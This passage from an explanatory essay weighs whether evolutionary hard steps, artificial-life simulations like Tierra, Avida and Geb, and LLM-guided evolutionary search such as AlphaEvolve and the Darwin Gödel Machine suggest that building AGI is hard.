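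Comparisons between living species fit this idea. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* lists studies that link brain size in primates to social learning, group size, long life and technical innovation. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. Living among others may therefore have favoured brains that were also better at solving problems alone, although a comparison of two species can't rule out other causes.

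Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the process takes off only under a narrow range of conditions. Boyd and Richerson had already identified one possible obstacle. An animal with an unusual talent for learning complicated techniques gains little from it if nobody around it has any to teach. Natural selection may therefore not favour the talent until there is enough culture to learn from.

Starting this feedback may have been a hard step between clever animals and humans. Once it started, brains could have grown quickly even if the start was very unlikely, so their rapid growth is no evidence that starting was easy. The better evidence is how soon it started after ape-like animals appeared, and this gives some support to an easy step, as the previous section explained.

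### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

If human ability comes mainly from better reasoning in each brain, engineers building AGI have to discover how that reasoning works, but a single machine that had it could be very capable. If it comes mainly from culture, engineers may need only a small change in design, but a machine with a brain like ours would be no more capable than a clever ape unless it had a culture to learn from.

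Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from human history in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The book collects their 2008 online debate about whether AI systems could improve themselves so fast that a small project would overtake the rest of the world.

Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team presented the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to use his tools to build better tools, and those to build even better ones. But his team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson inferred that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why an AI project should be different.

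Yudkowsky thought the better comparison was with the arrival of human brains, which, unlike Engelbart's team, had taken over the world. He attributed the difference mostly to what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly the results of a process feed back into it. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would benefit more from past successes than human teams with good tools would.

Most of the evidence in this section fits Hanson's view of how people came to know so much. It does less to explain why chimpanzees, which also live in communities and copy each other, have accumulated so little knowledge. Some difference between their brains and ours must matter, as Yudkowsky's comparison suggests, even if it is small. But the comparison isn't enough to support his argument, because humans took over the world as a growing population with a shared culture rather than as one mind improving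 itself.

### Can AI inherit culture from text?

Engineers do not have to recreate human culture, because a great deal of it is already in writing. Large language models learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and this teaches them facts, arguments and methods that took people thousands of years to work out. So even if cumulative culture needed extraordinary luck to begin, engineers do not need the same luck, because their machines can learn from the culture that resulted.

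Machines also have an advantage in passing on what they learn. In Henrich's model, culture decays when learners lose too much skill in copying others. Engineers can copy a trained program exactly, so α, the loss in copying, is zero, and even a very small population of programs would keep all its skills.

But a lot of culture isn't written down. Herrmann and colleagues note that children acquire many practical skills by working alongside experts, and Vaesen and colleagues describe how Tasmanians passed on knowledge through song, dance and stories. Text is probably a better source for learning mathematics or programming than for learning to repair a roof. Developers can partly fill the gap with video and robot data, but they have to collect it.

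Language models are also much less efficient learners than children. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text. Leading models train on trillions. They can acquire human culture without a child's talent for learning only because there is so much text. Their inefficiency matters more where there are few examples to learn from.

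Schilling's point about invention applies to machines as well. A system that could only repeat its training data would inherit culture without adding to it. But machines can learn from more than text. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than the best earlier programs. Developers now train language models by trial and error too, especially on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This is harder where nobody can quickly tell whether a new idea is good.

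So culture makes AGI look easier to build, but it also makes the evolutionary argument less relevant. Evolution produced brains that learn from other people while growing up in a body and a community. It never produced anything that learned mainly by reading, so human intelligence doesn't show that this method works. The best evidence of how far learning from text can go is the performance of language models.

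## Which hard steps would make AI hard?

A hard step in evolution would make AI hard to build only if engineers had to repeat it. Most of the proposed hard steps concern how organisms live rather than how they think, so intelligent life could be extremely rare even if intelligence is fairly easy to design.

Some of the luck in our history was that our ancestors survived. According to Nautilus' *We Got Lucky as a Species* (2026), geneticists in Shanghai estimated from modern genomes that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. If they had died out, there might be no humans, but a human-like brain would be no harder to design.

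Other steps may have been hard only because evolution has no foresight. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the example of the freely turning wheel. Wheels are so efficient that cells use one in ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes most of their fuel. But evolution has produced them only a handful of times, because there are few useful stages on the way to a wheel. Engineers can imagine the finished wheel and build it. Yudkowsky infers that even a step so unlikely that it made mice 10^50 times rarer in the universe might be easy for engineers.

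He also argues that natural selection is such a poor designer that a problem it solves after 10^100 tries can't be very hard in absolute terms. This goes too far, because a random 100-digit combination takes about 10^100 tries to guess, however clever the guesser. Engineers do better than blind search only when they can learn something about the answer without trying every possibility.

### Sorting the candidates

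The table takes the usual candidates for hard steps, adds neurons, learning and language, and asks whether engineers have to solve each one again.

| Step | What engineers have already | Could it make AI hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Factories, and programs they can copy | No |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Electricity | No |
| Complex cells | Computer chips | No |
| Sex | The freedom to combine any designs they like | No |
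| Multicellular bodies | Machines with billions of parts | No |
| Neurons | Much simpler artificial neurons | Only if real neurons do something essential that artificial ones can't |
| Learning | Training methods that need far more examples than a child does | Yes, if AGI needs a better method that is hard to find |
| Language | Existing languages and trillions of words of text | Only if language depended on some further ability that text can't teach |

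Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolving the molecules that supply cells with energy may have taken a large part of all the natural selection on Earth. Engineers can skip that work because computers run on electricity. Yudkowsky notes that engineers have never built a machine that fully reproduces itself, so the origin of life might be hard for them too, but an AI system doesn't need to reproduce. Complex cells and multicellular life each took evolution about a billion years, but engineers have had no comparable difficulty building complicated things from complicated parts.

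Neurons are a more serious candidate, because convergent evolution can't show whether they were hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom thought that early neurons might have been extraordinarily hard to design, because even computer models that predict a neuron's behaviour well might miss something important. Language models have since made this less likely. Their artificial neurons do little more than add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function, yet networks of them can write programs and prove theorems.

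Learning is harder to dismiss. Animals may learn by a better method than the ones engineers have, which need a lot of data. If that method goes back to the earliest nervous systems, it could also have needed great luck to evolve.

### Baum and the organisation of the genome

The table may separate bodies from minds too neatly. Shulman and Bostrom report that the AI researcher Shane Legg counted only the period since nervous systems appeared as relevant to AI, while Eric Baum, another AI researcher, argued that some earlier developments mattered too. Baum thought the organisation of the genome made evolution better at searching for new designs.

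Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, uses limbs to explain this. Muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit whatever bones are there, so a single mutation can produce a different limb that still works. If the genome specified each part separately, a mutation that changed the bones would need matching mutations in everything else. In flies, one mutation can put legs where the antennae should be. This may leave the fly worse off, but it still produces a recognisable body part, so much of evolution's search is among designs that make some sense.

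If Baum is right, counting only the time since the first neurons underestimates the work behind human intelligence, because evolution's search process had already been improving for billions of years. Anyone who tried to repeat only the later part would need to start with something comparable to what had evolved by then.

Some evidence suggests that evolution can make such improvements without extraordinary luck. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short stretch of repeated DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a switch. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* found something similar in self-replicating computer programs. Their mutation rates, and the kinds of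 mutations they were likely to have, evolved in ways that helped later innovation. But these are small improvements, and the bacteria only needed to return to states they had already been in.

Baum thought it was hopeless either to simulate evolution or to write an intelligent program by hand. Modern AI developers do neither. In an artificial neural network, slightly changing the strength of a connection usually changes the output slightly, so a training program can calculate which changes will reduce the errors. Engineers can therefore search by making small, meaningful changes, as Baum thought the genome had allowed evolution to do. He warned that automatic methods would memorise examples instead of learning to solve new problems. Language models do memorise some of their training text, but they also solve problems that were not in it.

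### How many hard steps could be recent?

The dates can help here, because the steps most relevant to AI came late. Suppose there were six hard steps, which is the higher of Carter's two later estimates, and that the last one happened about now. Under the hard-steps model, the other five are like five random points in the 4.5 billion years since the Earth formed. Each has a chance of d/4.5 billion of falling in the last d years, so:

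chance that at least one of the five falls in the last d years = 1 − (1 − d/4.5 billion)^5

| Period | Length | Chance that it contains any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.7% |
| Since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, on Yudkowsky's estimate | 50 million years | 5% |
| Since our ancestors split from those of birds | 300 million years | 29% |
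| Since early nervous systems | 600 million years | 51% |

Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that at most one hard step has happened since the split from chimpanzees. The calculation makes a second hard step in that period improbable, but it does not rule out a single one, because it assumes that the last hard step happened about now.

The result for early nervous systems is much less reassuring. There is about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one of the five earlier steps came after early nervous systems appeared, and a 13 per cent chance that two or more did. But a hard step in that period could have been a change in animals' bodies, such as the lungs or limbs needed to live on land. The abilities of octopuses and crows also make it less likely that evolving complex brains from simple nervous systems was a hard step.

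These figures depend on the number of steps. With four in total, the chances are 0.4 per cent since the chimpanzee split and 35 per cent since early nervous systems. With ten, they are 1.2 and 72 per cent. Starting the clock 4.2 billion years ago, when the Earth may have become habitable, makes little difference. The model's other assumptions matter more. It gives each step a constant chance per year, requires the steps to happen in order and ignores disasters that undo earlier steps. Such disasters could make recent hard steps more likely.

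### Was the last step too quick to be hard?

Yudkowsky argues that there was too little time for a hard step in the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin that walked upright and had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. He thinks the period from mouse-like ancestors to humans is probably too short as well, and that a hard step is more plausible in the gap between spiders and lizards.

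The short time between a step and the present is no evidence that the step was easy. Observers should appear soon after the last hard step, because only easy steps remain. If the last hard step happened two million years ago, we would expect to exist at about this time.

The time before the last step is better evidence. A hard step usually happens long after it becomes possible. If only *Australopithecus* could have taken the last step, it happened within about four million years of becoming possible, and in the model a hard step has less than a half per cent chance of happening that soon. But if the right mutation could have happened in any mammal over the past hundred million years, it isn't surprising that it happened in one of our recent ancestors. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on what the last step required. The earlier estimate that our date is about 18 times as likely if the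 last step was easy has the same weakness, because it assumed that the step became possible only with ape-like intelligence.

Yudkowsky has another argument that doesn't depend on observer selection. Humans and chimpanzees share nearly all of their brain structures, so he compares human intelligence to icing on a chimpanzee cake. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. This argument is reasonable if engineers build something like an animal's brain. But language models could write essays before robots could move as well as a cat, so engineers are not following evolution's order. A system may therefore have abilities that only humans have without all the abilities that humans share with chimpanzees.

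He also says that if there were a hidden hard step before mice, engineers would see many different AI systems improve for a while and then get stuck at about the same point, somewhere below a mouse's general intelligence. In 2013 he saw no particular sign of this, and AI has since gone far beyond mice in language and mathematics. Success in mathematics doesn't rule out the one complicated exception he allowed for, in which AI gets far ahead of simpler animals in some respects but still lacks one vital thing that mice have.

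### The genetic code and language

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, a 2026 paper by Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues, proposes that the two greatest obstacles were the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language. Carter had suggested the genetic code in 1983, but neither obstacle appears explicitly in Hanson's list or among the five candidates that Mills and colleagues examined.

Both involve a code that is useless without something to interpret it. Cells read their genes with molecular machinery that the genes themselves encode. Similarly, people need shared conventions to understand words, and they pass on many of those conventions in words. Prokopenko and colleagues call a transition an algorithmic bottleneck only if it produces a symbolic code, an interpreter that can carry out the code, and a loop in which the code helps to specify or maintain the interpreter. The evolution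 of multicellular bodies may have been hard, but it doesn't meet this definition.

The proposed difficulty is coordination. Prokopenko and colleagues compare it to a saddle-shaped surface, like a mountain pass. A ball rolling down the ridge towards the pass may get close to it, but a slight push to either side sends the ball down into a valley. Similarly, a population may move towards a shared code until errors or cheating push it off course. Early humans, for example, could get more food by hunting large animals together, but someone who couldn't rely on the others was safer hunting alone. Language makes cooperation more reliable, but it needs some cooperation to develop.

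This would also explain how a hard step could come early. Early life might have become stable without a genetic code, relying on networks of RNA molecules, and grown less likely to evolve one over time. On planets where a code did evolve, it would therefore appear soon after life began. The late-step calculation wouldn't apply to such steps, because it assumes a constant chance per year. But an easy step would also come early, so the early date doesn't support the proposal. Prokopenko and colleagues present it as a conjecture, without estimating any probabilities, and admit that they may be generalising too much from the one history we know.

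Even if language was a bottleneck for evolution, it shouldn't be one for engineers. It was hard for creatures without a language to agree on one, but engineers already have thousands to choose from. They can also design a code and its interpreter together. For example, programmers often write a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, in the same language it translates. They first write a simpler version in another language. Prokopenko and colleagues distinguish between a species' capacity for language and its chance of reaching language by natural selection, and they don't claim that apes are incapable of language.

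*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) proposes a related step, "reflection", as the last major change in the design of brains. In computing, reflection means that a program can read and modify its own instructions. Ordinary computers can do this because they store programs in the same memory as data. They could do it for decades without being intelligent, so reflection can't be all that separates humans from other animals.

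### A lucky module

The calculation allows one hard step in our recent past, and *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, suggests what it might have been. The essay compares designing AGI to solving NP-complete problems, whose answers are quick to check but which no known method can solve efficiently in every case. An efficient solution to one of these problems would give an efficient solution to all the others. AGI would be similarly powerful, since people could hand it any other problem, so the essay conjectures that finding a program for AGI is also intractable. If so, evolution would have succeeded only by extraordinary luck, somewhere in an infinite universe.

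That seems to conflict with the rapid and apparently smooth evolution of humans from apes. To explain this, the essay divides intelligence into an easy module, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard module, which it can't. Our ancestors at first had an early version of the easy module, working with a crude substitute for the hard one. Then the hard module appeared by luck, perhaps in an ancestor much like a chimpanzee, and selection quickly adapted the easy module to use it. Fossils would show brains improving rapidly, with no sign of the improbable event that made this possible.

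If this is right, engineers could not design the hard module themselves. They would have to copy it from the human brain, and could then improve only the easy module around it.

The essay also says the proposal would be less plausible if the hard module needed an ability that had evolved only shortly before it, because the module would then have appeared suspiciously soon after becoming possible. The essay's best candidate for such an ability is hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago. If the Earth will suit animals like us for another 600 million years, a hard step that became possible with hands would have about a 14 per cent chance of happening as early as it did, given that it happened at all. That chance is too high to rule the proposal out.

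Anatomy is more of a problem for the idea of a hard module, since the human brain has no obvious new part. A complicated module would also have had little time to evolve since the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, and a mutation that is useful only in combination with that gene gains little until the gene has spread. With 20-year generations, there has been time for only about 340 such changes in sequence. The hard module must therefore have been fairly simple, appeared in one enormous leap or existed earlier for some other purpose.

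The analogy with NP-complete problems is also weak. One reader of the essay replied that an NP-complete problem can still be easy except in extremely large cases. Another pointed out that engineers need only some program that reaches human level, not the shortest or best one. The author conceded that human-level AI could be feasible even if the conjecture were true. Language models are also evidence against the proposal, since they can reason about a very wide range of subjects and developers built them without copying any module from a brain. A defender of the proposal would have to name an important ability that language models lack and that further training can't provide.

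### Dead-end designs

Difficulty could also stay hidden if evolution usually produces nervous systems that can't develop into human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with animals, but that very few of the possible designs can develop that far. In their scenario, whichever design comes first fills the available niches and prevents others from evolving. If only one design in a million can lead to human-level intelligence, only about one in a million of these planets can ever produce it.

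Neither of the main tests that work under SSA would detect this possibility. Nervous systems would evolve just as quickly on the successful planets as on the others, so the dates would look the same and the hard-steps model would not count this as a hard step. Convergent evolution wouldn't reveal it either, since the luck came before the lineages split.

Engineers could run into dead ends too. If nearly every laboratory used the same kind of network and bought hardware designed for it, a limitation of that network could delay the whole field. But in engineering, the first design doesn't permanently exclude its rivals, because researchers can abandon it or keep using it while they try something else. They can also study the human brain, a design that works.

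## Why has simulated evolution not produced intelligence?

Simulated evolution has probably not produced intelligence because its runs have been tiny compared with natural evolution, and because most stop producing anything much more complex long before matching even an insect's abilities. This failure is therefore only weak evidence that intelligent designs are rare.

According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, enough selection on a fast enough computer would eventually produce human-level intelligence. Researchers in the field of artificial life have been running small experiments of this kind for more than thirty years. They usually start with a short program that copies itself with occasional errors. The programs compete for resources such as memory or processor time, so errors that help a program copy itself faster become more common.

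### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray describes one of the first such worlds, Tierra, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Processor time served as energy and memory as living space. Ray put a single program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself, into a memory that held about 60,000. Its descendants soon filled 80 per cent of the memory, and the system then began killing programs to make room, starting with the old and the error-prone.

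An ecology evolved from this one ancestor. Parasites only 45 instructions long had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts became immune, and a new parasite evolved that could get round the immunity. Then came hyper-parasites, which took over the processor of any parasite that used their code and made it copy them instead. After these had driven the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions invaded their colonies. All this took about a billion executed instructions. In a run of 15 billion, one program evolved "unrolling the loop", a technique programmers use to make code run faster.

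Tierra then levelled off. In Ray's longest runs without a built-in advantage for large or small programs, most programs stayed at around 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800. Ray never saw them grow substantially beyond that. Selecting for size produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions in one run, but longer programs are not necessarily more capable. The adaptations that Ray describes were all ways of copying faster or of exploiting other programs' copying, because nothing else gave a program an advantage in Tierra.

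### A complex function in Avida

Richard Lenski, who started the citrate experiment with *E. coli*, also studied evolution in Avida, a system where programs copied themselves and could earn extra processor time by doing other things. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested whether a complex ability would evolve more often if simpler abilities were useful too.

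Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not do any logic. Programs ran faster if they evolved any of nine logic functions, which they performed on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language had only one logic instruction, and a program had to use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU. The shortest version the researchers could write took 19 instructions.

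| Functions that earned extra processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that received extra time only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they went through more designs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations also rewarded for simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential. The researchers tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the simpler functions' rewards, with ten populations each, and EQU evolved in at least one population in every case.

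The 23 lineages that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 steps, each with at least one mutation, though 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. Some steps reduced fitness. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the program's fitness by more than half. Reversing that mutation in the first program to perform EQU left it unable to do so.

There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so a population that finds EQU after trying some ten million has not found it by chance. A path of useful intermediate stages, like the one that Non-hard Intelligence assumes, can make blind search far more efficient. But in Avida the researchers supplied the path. They knew which simpler functions could serve as parts of EQU, and nobody has a similar list for intelligence. EQU might still occasionally evolve without such help. After 50 failures in 50 populations,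 the chance of success could be as high as about 6 per cent per population.

### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida each started with a self-copying program written by people. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one would arise without help. The researchers filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 random strings of 64 bytes. In their main language, BFF, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined a random pair of strings, ran the pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again. Nothing rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and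 each other.

A follow-up from the same Google team casts doubt on this. The original study could detect replicators only once they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that recognises a single replicator and used it to compare the interacting programs with random guessing.

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
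| Programs interact | 5 million |
| Every byte is random | 29 million |
| Half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but the byte 64 counts as an instruction | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can make a program start copying in the right place. With that adjustment, guessing found a replicator about 50 times sooner than interaction did. Replicators needed interaction to spread, but interaction was not an especially good way to find them. The table also shows the advantage engineers have over blind search, since a little knowledge of what a solution needs made random guessing about 300 times faster.

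### Does any simulation keep producing novelty?

An artificial world that produces replicators may still level off as Tierra did. Researchers therefore look for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex adaptations. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers do not fully agree on its definition. Some require only a continual stream of new kinds of organism, while others also require growing complexity.

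Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to measure it. The researcher first chooses what to count, such as genes, genotypes or families of species, and gives each one a counter that rises by one for every unit of time it survives. If D is the number of kinds that exist at a given time, then:

total activity = the sum of all their counters

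mean activity = total activity / D

A third quantity, new activity, is positive when new kinds keep appearing that last long enough to suggest they are useful. Some would last by luck, so the researchers also run a "neutral shadow" of the simulation. The shadow has the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but chance alone decides which individuals reproduce or die. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptation.

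Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes. Class 1 systems show no adaptation beyond the shadow's level. In class 2, useful new kinds keep appearing, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits. In class 3, diversity keeps growing as well, so total activity has no apparent limit. The fossil record of the past 540 million years belongs to class 3. Echo, a simulated world whose inhabitants fight, trade and mate, never got beyond class 2. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not reach class 3 either.

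Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test, as its creator, Alastair Channon, reported in *Passing the ALife test* (2001). Geb's agents have small neural networks and move around a grid. Their reproduction doesn't depend on meeting a goal set from outside, and they have evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic each other. Geb later passed a stricter version of the test that regularly resets the shadow to match the real population.

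Channon then tested whether more computing power would make Geb's agents more complex, in runs that lasted up to years and billions of reproductions. He measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that helped to build its neural network. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* reports that enlarging the world or raising the limit on neurons soon stopped helping if the other stayed fixed. Raising both together kept increasing complexity, but only logarithmically. Each doubling of the scale added the same amount, so a thousandfold increase would add only about ten times as much as a single doubling. Channon thinks that matching the complexity of nature in a feasible time will almost certainly require much faster growth.

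A more recent attempt, described in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026), did less well. They ran a simulated ecosystem 20 times for two million steps each. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight of the runs, but no run passed when compared with a neutral shadow. They judged the graphs by eye. They also counted genes rather than species, so the result might be different for species.

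A simulation can also pass the test without coming close to producing intelligence. Geb's agents had at most 160 neurons, while a bumblebee has hundreds of thousands. The activity statistics detect new kinds of organism and interaction, but researchers also recognise other forms of open-endedness, including improvements in the ability to evolve and major transitions such as the origin of multicellular bodies.

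### Rewarding novelty

Some researchers have tried to prevent stagnation by no longer rewarding progress towards a fixed goal. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, rewards behaviour unlike anything the search has produced before. In one of their experiments, simulated robots had to leave a maze in which the most direct route was a dead end. Evolution succeeded in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, but in 39 of 40 when it rewarded them for finishing somewhere new.

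Novelty search works well in a maze because the maze has few useless places for a robot to go, and the search soon exhausts them. In a larger world, robots can differ in endless ways without becoming more capable, so the method needs a good measure of which differences matter.

POET, which researchers at Uber published in 2019, evolves the environment too. It starts with a two-legged walker on easy ground, makes altered copies of the terrain, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. A walker can also replace the one on another terrain if it does better there. POET produced walkers that could cross terrain where the same learning method failed when trained there from the start. But the terrain had only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, so a walker had little to gain from anything except walking well.

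More recent projects use AI models to measure novelty. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAL, which uses a model trained to match pictures with text. One version of ASAL compares images from different moments in a simulation and searches for worlds whose later images look least like any earlier ones. It found simple grid worlds that keep changing the way Conway's Game of Life does. Other versions found unfamiliar flocking patterns and new self-organising "cells". These worlds look new, but ASAL did not select for the ability to solve problems.

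*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) added a second model, which used a video of each simulation to propose what the simulation should turn into next. Novelty, scored as one minus the similarity between an image and the most similar earlier one, averaged only about 0.05. One version of the method raised the average by 0.009 between the first round and the last, and the other produced no measurable gain. In a run that began with "a flower", the second model proposed "fragment" four times in a row.

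### When a language model writes the mutations

Evolutionary systems have had much more practical success when a language model proposes the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model to suggest improvements, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

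The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the idea to coding agents, which consist of a language model and the software that lets it edit and run code. The agents rewrite their own software, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system keeps an archive of agents and branches new versions from them, so it can explore several lines of descent at once. After 80 rounds, its best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start.

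Its successors changed how the search works. An agent with a high score may be a poor starting point for further changes, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours agents whose descendants do well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a score of 57 per cent on a smaller version of SWE-bench, which matched the best agents designed by people. The original system generates its ideas for improvement by a fixed method that people designed for coding. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can rewrite that method too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this has improved performance in more than one field.

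None of these systems searches blindly. In nature, being useful does not make a mutation more likely to happen, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human code and can read a program before deciding what to change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls models in this role "intelligent mutation operators". The systems therefore start with much of what evolution and human culture took so long to produce, and their success cannot show that blind search would produce it again. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improves only the software around its language model, not the model itself.

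Their success does support premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty, which says that if blind evolution can do something without special luck, it should not be extremely difficult for engineers. An informed search can succeed with dozens or thousands of trials where a blind search might need many millions, at least when a computer can check the results.

### Too little computation

A typical run is far too small to show whether blind selection can produce intelligence. The table compares two simulations to common estimates for bacteria in a flask and for insects.

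| Population | Alive at one time | Generations | Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Ray's longest runs | About 375 at first | About 9,000 | 80 instructions at first |
| A population in Avida | 3,600 | Up to 15,900 | 50 instructions at first |
| One of Lenski's flasks of *E. coli* | Several hundred million | More than 70,000 | 4.6 million DNA letters |
| The world's insects | About 10^19 | Hundreds of millions | Usually over 100 million DNA letters |

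A whole run of Avida contains at most about 57 million organisms, and the insects alive today outnumber them by more than 100 billion to one. Estimates of evolution's total computation differ greatly, but a run this small should not be expected to repeat the evolution of a brain. Failure is expected under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the failure hardly changes the odds between them.

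More computation would probably not be enough by itself, though. If computing power were the only limit, longer and larger runs should keep making progress. Instead, Tierra's programs settled into a limited range of sizes, and Geb's complexity grew so slowly that a trillionfold increase in scale would add only about 40 times as much complexity as doubling the scale once.

### Poor environments and weak encodings

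Most artificial worlds give their inhabitants little reason to become intelligent. Avida is the best evidence that this matters, because the researchers changed only the rewards and kept the language and population size the same. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau, and lists some proposed requirements for avoiding one, including a large range of possible states, interactions between species and organisation at several levels. Tierra's parasites show that interactions between species can drive an arms race without producing anything like a brain.

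The genetic encoding, the way a genome specifies an organism, may be just as important. Ray avoided ordinary machine code because it is "brittle", meaning that almost any mutation breaks the program. He gave Tierra only 32 instructions and let programs find code by matching patterns instead of by exact address, much as molecules bind to each other by shape. But a mutation in Tierra still changes individual instructions, and the rest of the program does not adjust to fit the way the tissues do in Baum's limb example.

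Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found an extreme case of a bad encoding. They repeated their experiment in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and no replicator appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes, and even a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none. But when they inserted a replicator by hand, its descendants often took over quickly. The environment could support replicators, so the difficulty was finding one.

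### Are intelligent designs really rare?

The rarity of human intelligence is a poor explanation for why simulated evolution has failed so far, because simulations stall well below the level that several animal lineages reached independently. A simulation that gets stuck at a few dozen neurons must therefore lack something that nature had, whether that is time, a demanding environment or a good genetic encoding.

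But good genetic encodings could themselves be rare. Crows and octopuses may both have inherited an unusually good one from their common ancestor. If so, the lack of such an encoding would explain why simulations have not produced intelligence, and would also make intelligence rare. Engineers would have to find an equally good encoding, although they could study the one in living cells.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a simulation produced steadily more capable organisms as it got more computing power, with everything else the same, computation would have been the main obstacle. If new challenges or a new encoding restarted progress with the same computing power, the old challenges or encoding would have been the obstacle. Researchers could also put a capable neural network into an artificial world, much as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did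 with replicators. If its descendants evolved simpler brains, intelligence probably hurt reproduction there more than it helped. If they stayed intelligent and multiplied, the world was suitable for intelligent organisms, but the search had failed to find them.

If huge simulations with many different environments and encodings repeatedly produced animals about as intelligent as crows and then got no further, the best explanation would be that human-level intelligence rarely evolves. No simulation has come close to producing crow-level intelligence, so simulated evolution has not yet tested the step from clever animals to humans.

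## How much computation did evolution use?

Animal nervous systems have probably performed between 10^41 and 10^52 arithmetic operations since they first evolved. The estimate depends mainly on how closely a computer would have to imitate a neuron. Even the lowest figure is about a million billion times the number used to train most of the latest AI models whose developers have given a figure. Developers are therefore not repeating evolution's work, and the total is at best a rough guide to how much computation they need.

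Researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A slow computer can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would need to be to repeat the evolution of intelligence with genetic algorithms. They counted neurons rather than animals because an evolutionary program has to run each brain design to test it.

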